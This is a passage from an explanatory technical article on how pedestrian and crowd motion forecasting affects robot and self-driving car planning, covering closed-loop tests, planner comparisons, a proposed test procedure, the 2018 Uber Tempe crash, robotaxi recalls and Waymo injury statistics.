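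A reactive planner, which drove straight towards the goal and adjusted only its speed, had no unsafe runs, but it stopped moving forward once the density passed 0.55 people per square metre. The researchers had kept it simple and tuned it never to take a risk, so the result does not rule out better reactive planners. People driving the robot by remote control also had no unsafe runs. The multiple-goal planner was nearly as fast as they were at most densities.

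The trial has other weaknesses. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the operator's presence probably influenced the crowd, since people may give more room to a robot with somebody walking beside it. Some of the non-cooperative planner's failures involved walls. Because it treated the crowd as impassable, it tended to send the robot along the edge of the room, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. A more precise robot might have had fewer unsafe runs.

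### Counting on people to give way

Choosing the most probable joint path has the same flaw as planning for the most likely future. If a person makes way in 90% of cases, she also makes way in the most probable joint path, and the robot starts along a route that depends on her doing so. A planner also can't use the 1% from the corridor as an estimate of risk, because it comes from the chosen constants rather than from measurements of how often people step aside.

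Trautman's answer is that if a person doesn't move aside as the robot approaches, the observations come to outweigh the expectation that she will, and the robot goes around her. He observed this in the cafeteria. It works if the robot still has room to change course when the evidence arrives. The reactive planner's top speed was 0.3 metres per second, and the robot needed half a second to stop from that speed, so it would travel at most 15 centimetres while stopping. At that speed, a robot can edge towards a group, see whether a gap opens and stop if it doesn't.

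Simulations can make this reliance look safer than it is. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, tested a planner that had no collisions in a crowd simulator. They then removed one pedestrian at a time from the ETH recordings and had the planner take that person's place. In 17% of the short runs, it came within 21 centimetres of somebody, the closest that any two people in those recordings had passed. A planner trained by trial and error, which had no collisions in an earlier simulation study, also came that close in 17% of runs. Trautman and Patel attribute the difference to simulated people giving way too readily.

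The improved cooperative planner reduced the rate to 5%. The test was harsh because recorded people can't react to a robot, but also lenient because they had already made room for the pedestrian the robot replaced. The paper included no trial with real people.

For a car, a wrong guess about who will give way is far more serious. Suppose keeping 50 km/h on the wet road would persuade 99% of people at the kerb to wait. Driving on would still have an expected cost of 10 because of the remaining 1%, against 0.4 for easing off at the original 30% chance of crossing. Easing off may encourage people to cross, an effect that Phiquepal and Toussaint acknowledge their planner leaves out. If it doubled the chance of crossing to 60%, the expected cost of easing off would rise to 0.7, still less than that of braking at once, and the car could stop for anyone who stepped out.

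## Testing the forecaster and planner together

Forecast scores come from recordings, in which nobody responds to the car or robot that will use the forecast. A closed-loop test lets the machine act on its forecasts and observe what happens next, and measures results such as collisions, delays and abrupt braking. Forecasters often rank differently in closed-loop tests than they do on recordings.

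### Why a lower error may not help

The woman at the kerb may step out if a car slows near her and wait if it keeps its speed. A recording shows only how she responded to what the recorded car did. So a forecaster can be accurate on that recording but wrong once its own forecasts change how the car drives.

Most errors also make no difference to the plan. Suppose 1% of people at a kerb cross. One forecaster predicts exactly where people on the pavement will be but leaves out the crossing, so its average error after 3 seconds is 1% of 5.9 metres, or 6 centimetres. Another gives the crossing the correct 1% probability but puts everyone half a metre too far back, so even its closest path is half a metre off. The first forecaster's error is about eight times smaller, but with the earlier penalties, it makes the car drive on at an expected penalty of 10, when the penalty for braking would be 1.

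Finally, as with the slow diffusion models described earlier, a forecast can arrive too late for the car to stop.

### Tests in driving simulators

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, ran eight forecasters in a simulator where other road users react to the car. They drove 50 scenarios with each forecaster and used two planners. The simpler one avoids a single predicted path per road user. The other, DESPOT, runs the forecaster repeatedly as it searches through many ways the scene could develop. The driving score combined speed, smoothness and how often the car came within 1 metre of someone. It used these close approaches instead of collisions because DESPOT rarely caused collisions.

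A forecaster's error on recordings from the same simulator did not reliably predict its driving score. With the DESPOT planner, larger errors tended to go with better driving, though the trend was not statistically significant. When the researchers measured errors during the drives, lower errors did go with better driving. They attribute 77% of the original mismatch for the simpler planner, and 70% for DESPOT, to the way each forecaster changes the car's behaviour and therefore everyone else's. Worse driving could also cause larger errors, since a car that brakes abruptly makes the people around it harder to predict.

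Computing time also affected driving performance. The table shows driving scores with the DESPOT planner (higher is better) when the simulator ran at normal speed and when it ran slower to allow more time for computation.

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Normal speed | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
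| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a transformer | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest recorded neighbours | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

At normal speed, the forecasters ranked almost in order of running time, with the fastest first. When given 30 times as long to compute, the LSTM slightly outperformed the constant-velocity model, but no network outperformed the constant-acceleration model.

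Benchmarks that use only one forecast per scene can also miss improvements that appear when forecasters re-plan repeatedly. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) trained driving forecasters on the consequences of their own predictions instead of only on recorded histories. This training made no real difference with a single 6-second forecast, but it cut collisions by 17% to 35%, depending on the recordings, when the forecasters re-planned as often as possible.

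In *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025), larger average forecast errors correlated with better driving across 9,059 scenes (0.34 to 0.40). This doesn't show that bad forecasts help, because each correlation compares scenes for a single forecaster and may reflect differences between the scenes, such as faster traffic, which is harder to predict. Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards widely spread forecasts in dangerous scenes and accurate ones elsewhere. Better scores went with better driving for all three forecasters, but the correlations were weak (0.18 to 0.27). The correlation between spread alone and driving performance was about +0.6 for one forecaster and −0.6 for the other two, so wider forecasts are not reliably better.

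Some tests on recordings predict closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores for eight driving systems and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between a combined score from recordings and a closed-loop driving score. The combined score rates the car's own plan, including its progress and collisions, rather than the distance between forecast and recorded paths. Progress predicted the closed-loop score much better than the collision measure (0.83 against 0.45), partly because the closed-loop test penalises slow driving.

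### Tests with robots and people

In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested a ball-balancing robot in a 3.6 by 4.5 metre space. They gave the same planner one of three forecasts: constant velocity, one sample from Social GAN, or 20 samples from the same network. With 20 samples, the planner averaged the cost of each candidate movement across them.

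The tests included 20 trials per forecast with three people walking normally. In another 10, one person walked straight across without making way for the robot, and in a further 10, one person set off and then quickly turned back. The table gives the average forecast errors.

| Forecast | Walking normally | Not giving way | Turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m | 0.33 m | 0.46 m |
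| Social GAN, 1 sample | 0.36 m | 0.39 m | 0.50 m |
| Social GAN, 20 samples | 0.26 m | 0.28 m | 0.35 m |

The errors for 20 samples apparently count only the sample closest to the person's actual path, so part of that improvement comes simply from drawing more samples. The forecasts made no statistically significant difference to the robot's travel time or its smallest distance from a person, but with so few trials, only a large benefit would have been detectable. The robot also chose among ten straight movements lasting 1 second, so it couldn't plan to go forward now and turn aside later. Participants said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with Social GAN, but the study did not measure this.

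A larger experiment also found that prediction accuracy was a poor guide to how well a robot navigated. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, analysed data from 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of participants built towers of blocks while a robot moved between the same tables in a space 3.5 metres square. The robot either ignored people, assumed they would stand still or move at constant velocity, used a transformer trained on recorded pedestrians, or used a planner that assumes people will also help avoid collisions.

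The constant-velocity model had the lowest error at both sites. Across the study, lower prediction errors were associated with lower human and team productivity, and had no significant relationship with discomfort or workload. The link with productivity doesn't mean that accurate forecasts slow people down, because someone who walks around more may finish more work and be harder to predict than someone standing at a table.

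Stratton and colleagues found that forecasts with the same average error could have very different errors in speed. If a forecast underestimates someone's speed, the robot may start to pass in front of them and block their way. People also did less than the robot to avoid collisions, and in Michigan they moved slightly towards collisions on average. The robot that ignored everyone had the highest team productivity, but people found it less comfortable than the one with the transformer. Testing a robot that ignores people was possible because its top speed was 0.3 metres per second, and the result can't be applied to cars.

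The transformer could output 20 modes, but the robot used only one sample from the most likely mode, so this study did not test whether planning with several futures helps.

*SICNav-Diffusion* (Samavi, Lem and colleagues, 2025) plans with several predicted futures. The robot uses joint forecasts from a diffusion model and adjusts the predicted paths so that nobody collides, while optimising its own path. It was tested in 240 laboratory runs and over more than 8 kilometres outdoors. The program favours whichever predicted future best suits the robot's goal. In the paper's example, the robot goes right and the person is predicted to go left. If the person instead moves to the same side as the robot, the plan is no longer collision-free and the robot has to re-plan. This is a serious concern given the low cooperation in Stratton and colleagues' study.

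### Does planning with several futures help?

Few studies vary only the number of futures the planner considers. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) compared a planner that uses only the most likely path with a contingency planner that prepares for several. The comparison used 50 difficult driving scenes, in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The table shows the share of scenes with an at-fault collision and an overall driving score from 0 to 1. The averages for the six networks are calculated from the paper's results.

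| Forecast | Likeliest path only | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|
| Six networks, average | 13% / 0.65 | 5% / 0.82 |
| Simple rules of motion | 18% / 0.70 | 4% / 0.75 |
| Perfect forecast, one path | 12% / 0.75 | 2% / 0.88 |

The contingency planner reduced the collision rate by an average of 8 percentage points with the networks and by 10 points with the perfect forecast. With 50 scenes, a single collision changes the rate by 2 points. The perfect forecast contains only one future, so the 10-point improvement must come from other differences between the planners. The contingency planner also drove more slowly. The driving score improved by 0.17 with the networks and 0.14 with the perfect forecast, which may reflect a small benefit from considering several futures.

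Bouzidi and colleagues also found that a network with 86% fewer parameters drove as well as or better than its full-sized version. They attribute some poor driving to forecasts that jump between futures from one moment to the next, causing a planner that follows only the most likely path to brake and accelerate abruptly. Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship between such jumps and driving quality. The evidence in *Closing the Loop* rests largely on two versions of one forecaster, so the disagreement is unresolved.

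Poddar and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of predicting several futures in tests with a real robot. They used the same network and planner with one sample and with 20, and found no significant benefit from the extra samples. In Huang's simulation, described earlier, planning with the full distribution instead of the mean path prevented nearly all collisions, but Huang designed that task around a dangerous fork. Together, the results suggest that predicting several futures helps a great deal at some forks and little elsewhere, but real-world trials have not yet measured how much it helps at those forks.

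"Multimodal" planning can also mean considering several paths for the car itself, rather than several possible futures for the people around it. *HYPE* (2025) varied the number of paths it proposed. Going from one to three raised the planning score from 0.881 to 0.900, and using six added almost nothing more.

### Driving without a separate forecaster

Many researchers think a separate forecaster is unnecessary. An end-to-end driving network learns to turn sensor data directly into the car's path, and it may represent other people's possible movements internally. The network can use a glance or a hesitation that a list of positions leaves out, and training can concentrate on errors that affect driving. The closed-loop results above support the second point, because lower forecast errors often did not improve driving.

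Averaging is still a problem without the forecaster. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass a stopped cyclist on the left and half on the right. A network trained on squared error to output one path will average the two paths and steer at the cyclist. Averaging is harmless for some other choices. If 70% of drivers keep their speed near the kerb and 30% brake at 4 m/s², the average is gentle braking at 1.2 m/s², much like the easing off that worked well earlier.

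Recent end-to-end systems still collide often in difficult simulated tests. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) ran a network called VAD on 220 routes and recorded 117 collisions. When the test added a program that refines the network's path and controls how the car follows it, collisions fell to 97, and the rate fell from 8.2 to 5.6 per kilometre. In a test on 36 routes, removing an explicit check for overlap with other objects raised collisions from 10 to 17.

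*WorkIng* (2026) compared two end-to-end systems in simulated motorway roadworks. Their overall scores differed by only 0.02, but one completed more routes by driving aggressively, while the other broke fewer rules. Tests that replay recorded drives can't reveal this trade-off because the recording fixes the car's progress.

A learned world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change, often based on the machine's actions. A planner can use such a model to test actions without a separate pedestrian forecaster. Huang's *MDN-VJEPA* predicts a compact internal description of the scene instead of images. Like the earlier mixtures over whole paths, it keeps different futures separate by using one mode for the entire predicted sequence.

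The model also encourages agreement between forecasts over different horizons. With $Z_t$ for the internal description at time $t$, a direct forecast two steps ahead should match two single steps put together:

$$p(Z_{t+2}\mid Z_t)=\int p(Z_{t+2}\mid Z_{t+1})\,p(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)\,dZ_{t+1}$$

If the direct forecast gives the woman a 30% chance of having crossed, the combined steps should give 30% too. Huang cautions that the two forecasts could be consistent but both wrong in the same way. The modes also have no fixed meaning, so the mode that represents a crossing in one scene may represent something else in the next.

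World models like this one weaken the contrast between the two positions because they have no separate forecaster but still give explicit futures and probabilities. An engineer still has to translate each mode into people and positions before checking it.

### The case for an explicit forecast

Engineers can check the calibration of an explicit forecast, or replace it with the path the person actually took and see whether the car still fails. With a network that outputs only the car's path, they can see that the car failed to brake, but not whether the network failed to detect the person, predicted that she would stay put or didn't account for the risk. A network can also output forecasts, but they may have little influence on its driving.

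Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, argue for separate stages on these grounds. Their system estimates whether another vehicle will go straight, turn left or turn right, forecasts its path for each option, and calculates collision probabilities. In 100 simulated junction trials, the system had no collisions, while a planner that assumed constant velocity had 36. When given a randomly chosen intention instead of the estimated one, the system had 29 collisions. The full system took longer to cross, averaging 11.9 seconds compared with 7.7 in the constant-velocity planner's successful trials.

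The published design also has a weakness, because its planner acts only on the most likely intention. Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the intention widens the estimated spread of the vehicle's position, which makes the planner cautious. But that spread grows only when the intentions imply different current positions. Before the woman at the kerb turns, both intentions imply the same position, so the planner would act on the 70% chance that she stays. A reader can find this flaw in the planning rule, but in an end-to-end network it would show up only if a test happened to trigger it.

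Explicit checks can help learned planners too. *Mosaic* (2026) added the same checking program to a rule-based planner and a learned one. At-fault collisions fell from 25 to 17 with the rule-based planner and from 25 to 15 with the learned one. This supports keeping an independent check on the car's path, but it doesn't show that the check needs to consider several futures or that the rest of the system needs separate stages.

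### A test procedure

The first stage should use recorded forks, meaning groups of cases in which people with similar pasts did different things. The Forking Paths scenes, described earlier, are a starting point. Engineers should check that the forecaster includes each continuation, then run the planner on its forecast and calculate the cost of the chosen move under every continuation. With $a_{\hat p}$ for the move chosen using the forecast and $a_p$ for the move chosen using the true odds, the cost of a bad forecast is

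$$\mathbb E\,[C(a_{\hat p},Y)]-\mathbb E\,[C(a_p,Y)]$$

In the earlier wet-road example, a forecast of 51/49 instead of 70/30 adds no penalty, because the car eases off either way. If the forecast omits the crossing, the car drives on, which adds a penalty of 300 − 0.4 = 299.6. Recordings rarely reveal the true odds, so for this calculation engineers must either assume the odds or use simulated people whose odds they set.

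The next tests should use simulated people who react to the robot or car. Some should give way, some should keep walking and some should change their minds, because simulators often make people too cooperative. The simulator should run in real time so that slow forecasts arrive late, as they would on the road. To measure how much it helps to predict several futures, the engineers should run the same contingency planner in the same scenes with all of a forecaster's paths, with only the most likely one, and with a perfect forecast. Programs can also search for dangerous cases. For example, *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) generates five types of collision to expose weaknesses in driving planners.

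These tests need many runs. A system with no collisions in 100 independent runs could still have a true collision rate of about 3%, and it takes about 3,000 collision-free runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Reliably detecting a drop in the collision rate from 10% to 5% between two versions of a system takes roughly 430 runs of each, though testing both versions on the same scenes can reduce that number.

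Staged trials with people should follow only at speeds where the robot can stop safely. Trials with a car should use a soft dummy instead of a pedestrian. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* describes a simple layout with one starting point, three destinations and one to three pedestrians who cross the robot's path, walk alongside it or approach it. The trials should also include the uncooperative and distracted behaviour that Poddar and colleagues used. Participants should not know which forecaster is running, and the order of the forecasters should vary between groups.

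Throughout testing, the system should record its forecasts, their probabilities, the moves it evaluated and the time each step took, so that engineers can trace a failure to its cause.

| Sign in the record | Likely fault | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No predicted path resembles what the person did, even with many more samples | Missing mode | Add that path by hand and rerun the scene |
| The path is present, but such events happen much more or less often than forecast | Bad probability | Compare forecasts and outcomes over many similar cases, then substitute the measured odds |
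| The forecast was good and a safe move existed, but the robot hit someone or froze | Bad plan | Rerun with a perfect forecast |
| The forecast was right when calculated but out of date when used | Delay | Rerun with the simulator slowed down |
| The person changed course because the robot moved | Missing reaction | Repeat with the robot following a different path |

If a pedestrian crosses after a forecaster gave a 5% chance of crossing, that alone doesn't show the probability was wrong, since one in 20 such pedestrians should cross. Testing the planner with a perfect forecast is more decisive. In Bouzidi and colleagues' experiment, the simpler planner still collided in 12% of scenes with a perfect forecast, so a better forecaster alone could not have prevented those collisions.

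A very cautious robot is harder to diagnose. In a simulated crowd of eight, *CoCoNav* (2026) reached its goal in about 42 seconds, while another planner took over 100 because its safety regions were too large. Either a poor forecast or the way the planner turned past errors into a safety margin could have caused this.

Missing modes can produce other signs. When Xu and colleagues made a vehicle zigzag, which matched none of the three intentions in their model, the estimated probabilities kept switching among the three. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), a person circled a real robot, and the long-range uncertainty region grew because the forecaster had not fully captured the circular walk. Either sign can also occur when the modes are right but the evidence is unclear, so engineers should check whether any mode fits the person's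 movement.

The mode probabilities alone can hide the problem because they always add up to 100%. Suppose the forecaster includes only two modes, staying on the pavement and crossing, but the woman turns back the way she came. After 3 seconds she is 8.4 metres from the position predicted for staying and 5.9 metres from the one predicted for crossing. If the standard deviation around each predicted position is 0.5 metres, Bayes' rule makes crossing practically certain, even though she is about 12 standard deviations from the position predicted for it.

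## What crash records show

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had logged its software's predictions at each moment, so investigators could see which futures those predictions included and which they left out.

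### Several predicted paths, but no crossing

Uber's software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then generated several possible paths for the object, based on its previous positions and the typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was usually to follow that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as standing still.

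Two design choices kept the woman's actual path off the software's list of predictions. First, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, much like the zero weight on unmarked crossings discussed earlier. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's velocity, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Second, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class, and it changed hers repeatedly.

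| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Standing still, or along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
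| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The woman was walking across the road from left to right the whole time. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. That would have made sense if she had been standing still, but she was walking towards that side. By 1.2 seconds before impact, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

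The software then held back braking for 1 second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard, and the human operator could take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Such braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

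### What her movement alone would have allowed

A forecaster that ignored how the car classified the pedestrian and assumed she would keep walking at the same velocity could have given the car enough warning. The NTSB's measurements are detailed enough to check this with a rough calculation.

When the car first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation. The car's lane ran from about 10.2 to 14.3 metres from that kerb. If the car hit her near the middle of the lane, she walked 9.2 metres in the 5.6 seconds after detection, or about 1.6 metres per second. A constant-velocity forecast made 3.9 seconds before impact would have predicted that she would enter the lane 2.7 seconds later and reach the middle as the car arrived.

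At that moment the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. The software limited braking to $a=7$ m/s² and limited how fast braking could build up to $j=5$ m/s³. Full braking therefore took $t_j=a/j=1.4$ seconds to develop, and the stopping distance from speed $v$ was

$$v\,t_j-\frac{j\,t_j^3}{6}+\frac{\left(v-\tfrac12 j\,t_j^2\right)^2}{2a}=42\text{ metres}$$

The car had 32 metres to spare. It could have waited another 1.6 seconds, until 2.3 seconds before impact, and still stopped without exceeding those limits. A further half-second for the brakes to respond would not have changed the outcome.

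Even without stopping, the car would probably have missed her if it had braked steadily at 2.3 m/s² from the same moment. It would have arrived 1.5 seconds later, by which time she would have walked another 2.5 metres.

The forecast would not have needed to be certain either. Suppose the estimate of her velocity had a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. If she kept walking, she would have had about a 92% chance of being in the car's lane when it arrived. Even if nine in ten people in her position would have stopped to let the car pass, the chance of her being in the lane would still have been about 9%, or 90 times the braking threshold in the kerb example.

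This calculation uses her average speed over the whole crossing, which a forecaster would not have known. It would have had only 1.3 seconds of positions from the lidar, the car's laser scanner. But Schöller and colleagues found that a person's last movement alone was about as useful to their networks as a longer history, and the time to spare here allows for a less accurate estimate.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from her. Even if it had braked at once within the software's limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking force built up slowly. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. If it had done so after a 0.3-second delay, it would have hit her at about 19 mph.

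### Why the forecast was not the only cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

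The Board also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent about the automation. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. In late 2017, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The Board's other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

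The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, which Uber's setup switched off during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system active, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors were ideal and that braking began 1.4 seconds before impact. Emergency braking might therefore have saved her even without a better long-range forecast.

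After the crash, Uber changed its software to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians and to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it. Uber also removed the 1-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. This version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted the crossing and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. But it also included other changes, such as a different way of combining sensor data, so the test doesn't show how much the new forecasts contributed.

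### Recalls that name a wrong forecast

US companies file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they identify a safety defect. For robotaxis, the remedy is often a software update that the company has already installed. Three recall reports from the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox describe errors in anticipating movement.

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to software that may have wrongly predicted the towed vehicle's motion. Nobody was injured, and the recall covered 444 vehicles.

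The second collision shows how cars running the same software can make the same forecasting error in the same situation, so failures across a fleet are not independent. The filing doesn't record what motion the software had predicted.

A Zoox recall in May 2025 bears more directly on the need to model several futures. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) says that when a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi might then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to avoid a collision if the car stopped. An empty Zoox robotaxi had collided with a car in Las Vegas the month before, without injuries.

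It is unclear from the filing whether the forecast gave stopping too low a probability or left it out entirely. If it was left out, even a contingency planner would not have helped. Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. This fits the earlier braking calculations, since a slower car has more chance to recover from a wrong forecast.

The third recall concerned unnecessary braking. Zoox's *Chronology* of the recall describes two crashes in April 2024 in which a motorcycle hit a test vehicle from behind. In San Francisco, the software wrongly predicted a collision as a motorcycle approached quickly from behind and moved across the lane. In Las Vegas, it braked too hard for a cyclist alongside. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by its defects office, concludes that hard braking by Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category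 that includes motorcyclists and cyclists, and three caused injuries.

The kerb example left out the harm from these crashes. If one hard stop in 1,000 caused a collision as serious as hitting a pedestrian, the expected penalty for braking would rise from 1 to 2, and the braking threshold would double to 0.2%. A forecaster that exaggerates every danger can therefore cause injuries too.

Other recalls describe different faults:

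- In Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying beside a stopped robotaxi. In the incident that led to the recall, an e-scooter rider had hit the vehicle and fallen. The robotaxi started to move but did not touch the rider.
- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off too early. The software had reasoned that the car might be blocking the bus.
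- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove into motorway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise them or because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards.
- Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions.

In none of these seven recalls did the company attribute a collision to a wrong forecast of where a pedestrian would walk. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because companies can correct a forecasting fault in a routine update without filing a recall, and the filings are often too brief to trace a fault to one part of the software.

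### Hidden people and visible people

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car waiting in a queue, then crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph, where the limit was 25 mph. The girl had minor injuries.

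Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) notes that this figure comes from Waymo's own computer model.

This differs from Tempe, where the woman was in plain view for 5.6 seconds. A forecaster that predicts paths only for people it has detected makes no prediction for a child behind an SUV, so it misses the possibility that somebody unseen might come out of the gap. A planner can allow for this by slowing down near places where people could be hidden, even when it has detected nobody there.

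A small reduction in speed might have been enough. If the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph over a certain distance, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it completely from

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 16\text{ mph}$$

The crash happened about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. At 15 mph, the car would have stopped just short of the child, assuming that it started braking at the same place and that the brakes reached full force immediately.

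With the penalties from the wet-road example, slowing down is worthwhile if the collision it would prevent has a probability above 0.01%. The chance that a child will run into the road outside a school at drop-off time may well be higher. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the time, the nearby school and the children around it (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The NTSB had not yet determined the cause when it published its preliminary findings in March 2026.

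Public reports of people who were visible but misjudged are harder to interpret. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a two-year-old who fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father. The father says a Waymo stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her and nearly ran her over, while Waymo says the car would not have hit her. A forecaster could easily leave out a fall, since most people who start across a crosswalk keep walking. But the stopping distance alone doesn't show whether the car had allowed for a fall, reacted to it late or was going to stop anyway.

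In other cases, another driver starts a serious collision that involves a robotaxi. In Los Angeles in July 2026, a car hit a woman pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The following month in Dallas, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

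The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report of a similar case in Miami Beach. A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries, so Waymo had to report the crash. A better forecast of the cyclist's path might not have changed the outcome.

### Injuries across the fleet

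By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety page, Waymo counts seven crashes in which a pedestrian was injured. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance, so Waymo's count is 93% lower.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human crash rate comes from police reports and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding motorways. Waymo then weights this rate towards the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the number of injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), compared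 the same 11 crash types over 56.7 million miles.

The reduction is too large to be due to chance. With seven crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is 2.8 to 14.4, or a reduction of 84% to 97%. That range doesn't account for uncertainty in the figure for human drivers, which is adjusted for unreported crashes using a national estimate for all injury crashes. The estimate may not be right for pedestrians in these cities. Without the adjustment, the human figure would be about 63 and the reduction 89%.

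An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, covered fewer miles but included all types of crash that a person would normally report to the police. The study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

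The IIHS researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes met that standard. They found that only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles did (Carrier Management, 2026). Only Waymo's mileage was available, so they could not calculate a rate for Zoox or any other company.

### Why the totals do not isolate the forecaster

These figures are good evidence that Waymo's whole system injures fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from forecasting. An automated car doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted, and it may drive more slowly, see in every direction and brake sooner. Any of these differences could reduce injuries even if the car's forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that pedestrians keep walking in a straight line.

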